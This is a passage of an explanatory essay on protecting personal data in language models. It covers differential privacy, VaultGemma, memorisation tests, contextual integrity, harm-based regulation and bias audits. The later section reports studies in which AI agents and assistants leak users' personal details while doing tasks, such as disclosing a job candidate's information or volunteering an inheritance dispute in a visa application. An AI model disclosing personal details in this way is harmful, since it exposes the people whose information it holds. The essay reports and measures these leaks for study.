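The bound is about 76 percentage points for ε = 2 and about 5 for ε = 0.1. Fazlija and colleagues note that people can still make guesses from general patterns, such as estimating a salary from a job title. Protecting individual records also doesn't hide facts about the whole dataset, such as the share of patients with lung disease.

The usual way to train a model with this guarantee changes each training step:

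1. For each example in a batch, the program calculates the change to the parameters that would reduce the model's error on that example.
2. It shrinks any change that is larger than a fixed limit.
3. It adds the changes together, along with random noise in proportion to the limit.
4. It adjusts the parameters by the noisy total, divided by the size of the batch.

The limit stops an unusual record from having an unusually large effect, and the noise hides the effect that remains. None of these steps requires anyone to decide whether a record is personal or sensitive. The strongest argument for the method is that its guarantee holds whatever the record contains, including details that no detector would recognise.

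### The unit of protection

Someone still has to decide what counts as one unit, which could be a sentence, a document or everything about one person. If a fact occurs in k units, the guarantee for that fact weakens to about kε. With ε = 2 for each document, the limit for a fact in two documents is 4, which lets a 50% suspicion rise to 98%. With five documents, it could rise to 99.995%.

Hannah Brown and her co-authors argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* that information doesn't become less private just because more people share it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of files about offshore companies, for a year before publishing anything. A model trained on their emails could have learned the secret from many different messages. Removing duplicate text might not have prevented this, since the journalists could have described the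 same matter in different words.

A hospital can reasonably treat each patient as one unit, because it knows which rows, notes and scans belong to whom. This would protect Nora's phone number even if it appeared in 50 letters about her. It would protect her sister less well. If the sister is also a patient, her illness is in two units, because it appears in both her own record and Nora's note. If she has never visited the hospital, she has no unit, and only the limit on Nora's unit protects her.

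Web text is much harder to group by person. Google faced this problem with VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters released in September 2025. It was then the largest openly available model trained from the start with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025), the model's technical report, reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly two pages of text.

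These sequences do not correspond to individual people or documents. The training program split long documents and packed short ones together. It also sampled some documents more than once, up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. If a short web page about Nora was sampled twice, the limit for that page would be about 4 instead of 2.

Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in a Google blog post on VaultGemma that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model trained without that sequence, but the model can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. They add that protecting each user would be better where a developer can match data to users.

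Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, checked whether it produced the next 50, and found no memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran a similar test on passages that appeared at least five times in The Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly. Gemma 2 2B, a larger model with a similar training recipe but no differential privacy, reproduced 10.9%, and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 10.7%.

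These results are compatible. A random passage probably occurs only once or a few times, whereas Diwan and colleagues chose repeated ones, for which the guarantee is weakest. They didn't have VaultGemma's training data, so the passages may have been more or less common there than in The Pile. Their test still shows that "ε = 2" does not guarantee protection for every fact about a person.

### What the guarantee costs

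VaultGemma is much less capable than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size. On some tests it scores close to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
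| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |

Differential privacy accounts for only part of the gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma also used the older Gemma 2 recipe. But Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that private training currently produces models comparable to ordinary ones from about five years earlier. Private training also needs very large batches, so that the noise is small compared with the combined changes from all the examples. VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000 sequences, and Google trained it on 2,048 specialised chips.

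The largest loss in the table is on general knowledge. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) looked at factual errors more closely in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned (further trained) the existing model GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics, mostly too recent for GPT-J to have seen. They then asked the model to write articles on those topics and used another language model to check each claim.

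After fine-tuning without differential privacy, 37.7% of the model's claims were correct. With differential privacy, the figure was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model, before any fine-tuning, scored 32.9%. The drop from 37.7% to 33.8% was not statistically significant, but human checkers found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles. When the private models failed to learn a fact, they often gave a false one instead of leaving it out.

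In further experiments, Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to recur several times before a private model learned it. With stricter limits, the model failed to learn even facts that occurred much more often. The method is meant to do this, since a fact that occurs once may be someone's secret. But such a fact may also be the only description of how a rare disease responds to a drug. A hospital that trained a model on Nora's record this way would protect her, but the model might learn very little about her illness because so few patients have it.

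### Two ways to reduce the cost

Most words in an email reveal nothing private, so one way to lose less accuracy is to protect only those that do. *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2021) uses a program called a "policy function" to mark each token as sensitive or not. The training program adds noise where marked tokens are involved and trains normally on the rest. The privacy guarantee covers two datasets that differ only in an identity number, which count as "neighbours", but not two that differ only in "Hello there" and "Hi there".

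Shi and colleagues tested a small language model on Wikipedia text, with every digit marked as sensitive. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts new text better, was 61 without privacy protection, 306 with ordinary differential privacy and 160 with the selective version. Both private models had an ε of about 4.9, but the selective guarantee covered only the digits, which made up 2.8% of the tokens.

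The gain shrinks as the developer protects more of the text. In a test with GPT-2, perplexity was 20.5 without privacy and 27.1 with ordinary differential privacy. The selective version scored 22.6 when it protected names, dates, places and similar items, which were 16.4% of the tokens. It scored 25.6 when it also protected pronouns and the subjects and objects of sentences, for a total of 34.8% of the tokens.

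This method again depends on sorting the data, because its formal guarantee covers only what the policy function marks. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it may not protect details the function misses, such as the remark "I have two kids", which is revealing but hard to catch. They also tested a secret number that the function had failed to mark, and found that the model became more likely to reveal it as it got better at predicting text. For models of middling quality, selective training still exposed the number less than masking the other digits did.

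Developers more often reduce the drawbacks of differential privacy by training a model on public data without it, then applying it when they fine-tune the model on private data. Sinha (2026), in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, presented Google's tools for protecting a company's fine-tuning data with this method. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for AI services, reports that such fine-tuning performs almost as well as ordinary training on several tasks.

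Training first on outside images can make a private model much more accurate. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognising everyday objects, the best private model trained without outside images classified about 39% of images correctly, with ε = 8. A model first trained on four billion web images reached 86.8% with ε = 1, about the same as the best non-private model trained only on ImageNet. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) report both results in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, but doubt that the second model should be called private.

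Their main objection is that fine-tuning with differential privacy does not protect the data from the first stage. Web pages contain things that people posted for a narrow purpose, uploaded by mistake or published about someone else. If a "private" hospital model printed the neighbour's comment about Nora's sister, the hospital could only answer that the comment came from data it had not tried to protect. By calling the web data public, the developer has sorted it as not needing protection, without checking what it contains.

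Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini also question whether the accuracy would be as high on truly private data. In another common test, researchers train on ImageNet and then treat CIFAR-10 as the private dataset, although ImageNet already contains every kind of object in CIFAR-10. Medical images are much rarer on the web. One large web-trained model scored 59.6% on a medical imaging test without fine-tuning, which its developers described as only slightly better than guessing.

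They suggest using carefully curated sources for the first stage, or data whose owners have agreed to this use. That still involves sorting, but choosing a few hundred sources is much easier than judging every word. When they wrote, it was not known whether a model trained only on such sources would be good enough.

### Judging how information flows

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out a different approach in 2004, which she called contextual integrity. It judges whether passing on information is appropriate in a particular context, instead of asking whether the information is private in itself. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five features that describe such a flow. When Nora tells her doctor about her breathlessness, they are:

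- **the subject**, Nora
- **the sender**, also Nora
- **the recipient**, her doctor
- **the type of information**, her symptoms
- **the transmission principle**, the terms on which the information passes, here medical confidentiality

Changing any one of them can make the flow inappropriate. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data that a patient would expect a physician to see but not a bank's loan officer. The data would be correctly labeled "health data" in both cases, so the label cannot show which disclosure is wrong.

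This suits language better than labeling each word does. Brown and colleagues imagine that Alice texts Bob about her divorce. Bob replies by asking who will have custody of the children, and he later tells Charlie the news. If a developer deleted Alice's message, a reader could still infer the divorce from Bob's question, even though it doesn't mention one. Deleting everything Alice wrote, or even her whole conversation with Bob, would leave the secret in Bob's messages to Charlie.

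What needs to be kept secret also changes over time. The journalists' findings became public when they published the Panama Papers, but the names of their sources should stay secret. People deal with such changes by remembering what they were told and deciding whom to tell, so they can keep a secret without forgetting it.

The recipient is the hardest feature to settle for a training dataset. If only Nora's doctors can use a model trained on her note, the information may stay within the context in which she gave it, but if the hospital publishes the model, the recipient could be anyone, including the loan officer. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend training general models only on text that its authors meant for the public, then adapting them to a person's private data for that person's use alone. They concede that such text is hard to separate from text that is merely accessible.

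A model could also learn to judge from context which information is appropriate to share. Researchers have tested this mostly with information that users or documents supply while a model is working, and much less with memorised training data. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes the CIMemories test, in which a model has a store of facts about an invented person and carries out tasks such as applying for a bank loan. The test specifies which facts are appropriate to share for each task.

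*It Takes Two* (2026) used this test on a small model, Qwen3-4B. After 48 tasks, the model had inappropriately disclosed about 26% of the personal details at least once. Training it to take context into account kept the figure below 5%. Later fine-tuning may undo this training, though. *Privacy Collapse* found that harmless-looking fine-tuning, such as training a model to be more helpful, can lead it to volunteer personal details, for example by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

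Withholding everything would prevent these leaks but make an assistant useless for many tasks. *HEAMS* (2026) measured both problems across 729 tasks, using several ways of giving an assistant access to what it knows about a user:

| Access to the user's details | Inappropriate details disclosed | Tasks with a helpful answer | Helpful answer and no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
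| All details in the prompt | 50.8% | 94.7% | 29.1% |
| A memory system that recalls only what the task needs | 16.7% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

The restricted memory system did best overall, but it still failed on more than half of the tasks, by leaking something, being unhelpful or both.

More capable models also make such mistakes. In one case in *AgentCIScope* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disclosed information inappropriately while preparing an update on a job candidate from a recruiter's emails and documents. Across the agents tested, explicit identifiers such as credit card numbers were much safer than contextual details such as personal preferences.

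These leaks do not require an attacker. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested agents that operate ordinary computer programs and attributes their leaks to the agents including more information than the task needed. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes a planning method in which an agent considers, before acting, who will receive the information and what they could infer from it. The method cut privacy failures at individual steps by 53% to 80%, though it made some models less useful.

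*Privacy Conductor* argues for enforcing the rules outside the model, because models often fail to follow instructions to protect privacy. A separate program can withhold a patient's file from an assistant that is writing to a bank. This is harder with memorised text, because there is no file to withhold. The program would have to recognise Nora's details in the model's output, which again requires a detector.

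The tests also depend on someone deciding which disclosures are appropriate. Researchers can survey people about short scenarios, but a majority may see no harm in sharing an address that would endanger a woman in hiding. In *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue that much of this research borrows Nissenbaum's term without following the basic principles of her theory, which could lead to wrong conclusions and flawed designs. They also warn that small changes in a prompt can affect a model's answers. A good score may therefore show only that a model matched one set of labels for one set of prompts, which is weaker evidence than a mathematical guarantee.

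### Regulating harm and risk

Solove argues that the category of sensitive data covers almost everything, and he proposes basing the law on harm and risk instead. Companies would have to protect people in proportion to the harm and risk involved in collecting, using and transferring their data.

This could correct some mistakes in the existing lists by giving strong protection to the address of a woman in hiding and less to a record of a mild cold. Duties could also depend on who uses the information and for what purpose. A hospital that used Nora's diagnosis to plan her care would face fewer restrictions than a data broker that sold it to employers.

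One objection is that nobody can reliably predict harm when assembling a dataset, as the Dutch population registers showed. A developer who collects forum posts today doesn't know what future models will be able to infer from them. Companies also have an incentive to rate their own projects as low-risk, and a regulator may find it harder to dispute a forecast of harm than to show that a dataset contains diagnoses.

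Solove's argument suggests that a list of sensitive data doesn't avoid the need to predict harm, because in his view "nothing meaningful for regulation can be determined solely by looking at the data itself". The list's drafters have to predict harm for every future use, with even less information than the developer has. Solove would regulate use and transfer as well as collection, so a company would have to consider the risk again when its plans changed.

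That reply is convincing for a database that stays under the company's control, since the company can restrict access if the risk grows. It is less convincing for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies or reassess each new use, and so would have to plan for the worst plausible use before release. A legislator could also keep a list as a minimum and add duties based on risk, which would protect the hidden address without waiting for proof that a leaked diagnosis is harmful.

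### Why some labels are still necessary

Even if a developer could protect everyone without sorting the data, it would still need some sensitive labels to check whether a model treats groups fairly. CIPL gives the example of a bank that uses AI to assess mortgage applications. To find out whether the system rejects people of a certain ethnicity more often, the developer has to know the applicants' ethnicity.

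Suppose the system approves 70% of applicants from one group and 50% from another group of the same size. Without labels, the bank sees only an overall approval rate of 60%. The difference doesn't prove discrimination, because the groups may differ in income or debt, but the bank needs the labels to detect and investigate it. Deleting the ethnicity column would hide the difference and might not remove it.

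European law partly recognises this need. Article 10(5) of the AI Act allowed certain developers to use special category data to detect and correct bias, with safeguards. CIPL complained in September 2025 that the provision covered only high-risk systems and only the companies that supplied them, not those that used them. Developers also had to delete the data after correcting the bias, which made it hard to check whether the bias had returned. According to CIPL, Bahrain, Ghana, Jersey and South Africa have broader exceptions that allow the use of sensitive data to protect people from discriminatory decisions.

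Testing for bias doesn't require labeling every record or getting every label right. The bank could ask a sample of applicants to state their ethnicity and keep the answers in a separate file. If 10% of the labels in each group were wrong, the measured approval rates would be 68% and 52%, so the gap would shrink from 20 points to 16 but still be visible. By contrast, a detector that misses one name in ten leaves the people it missed exposed.

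The bank would still have to protect the file, because the labels that let an auditor find discrimination would also let an employee pick out applicants by ethnicity. The bank should give auditors access only for the tests and keep the file away from the people who decide on loans.
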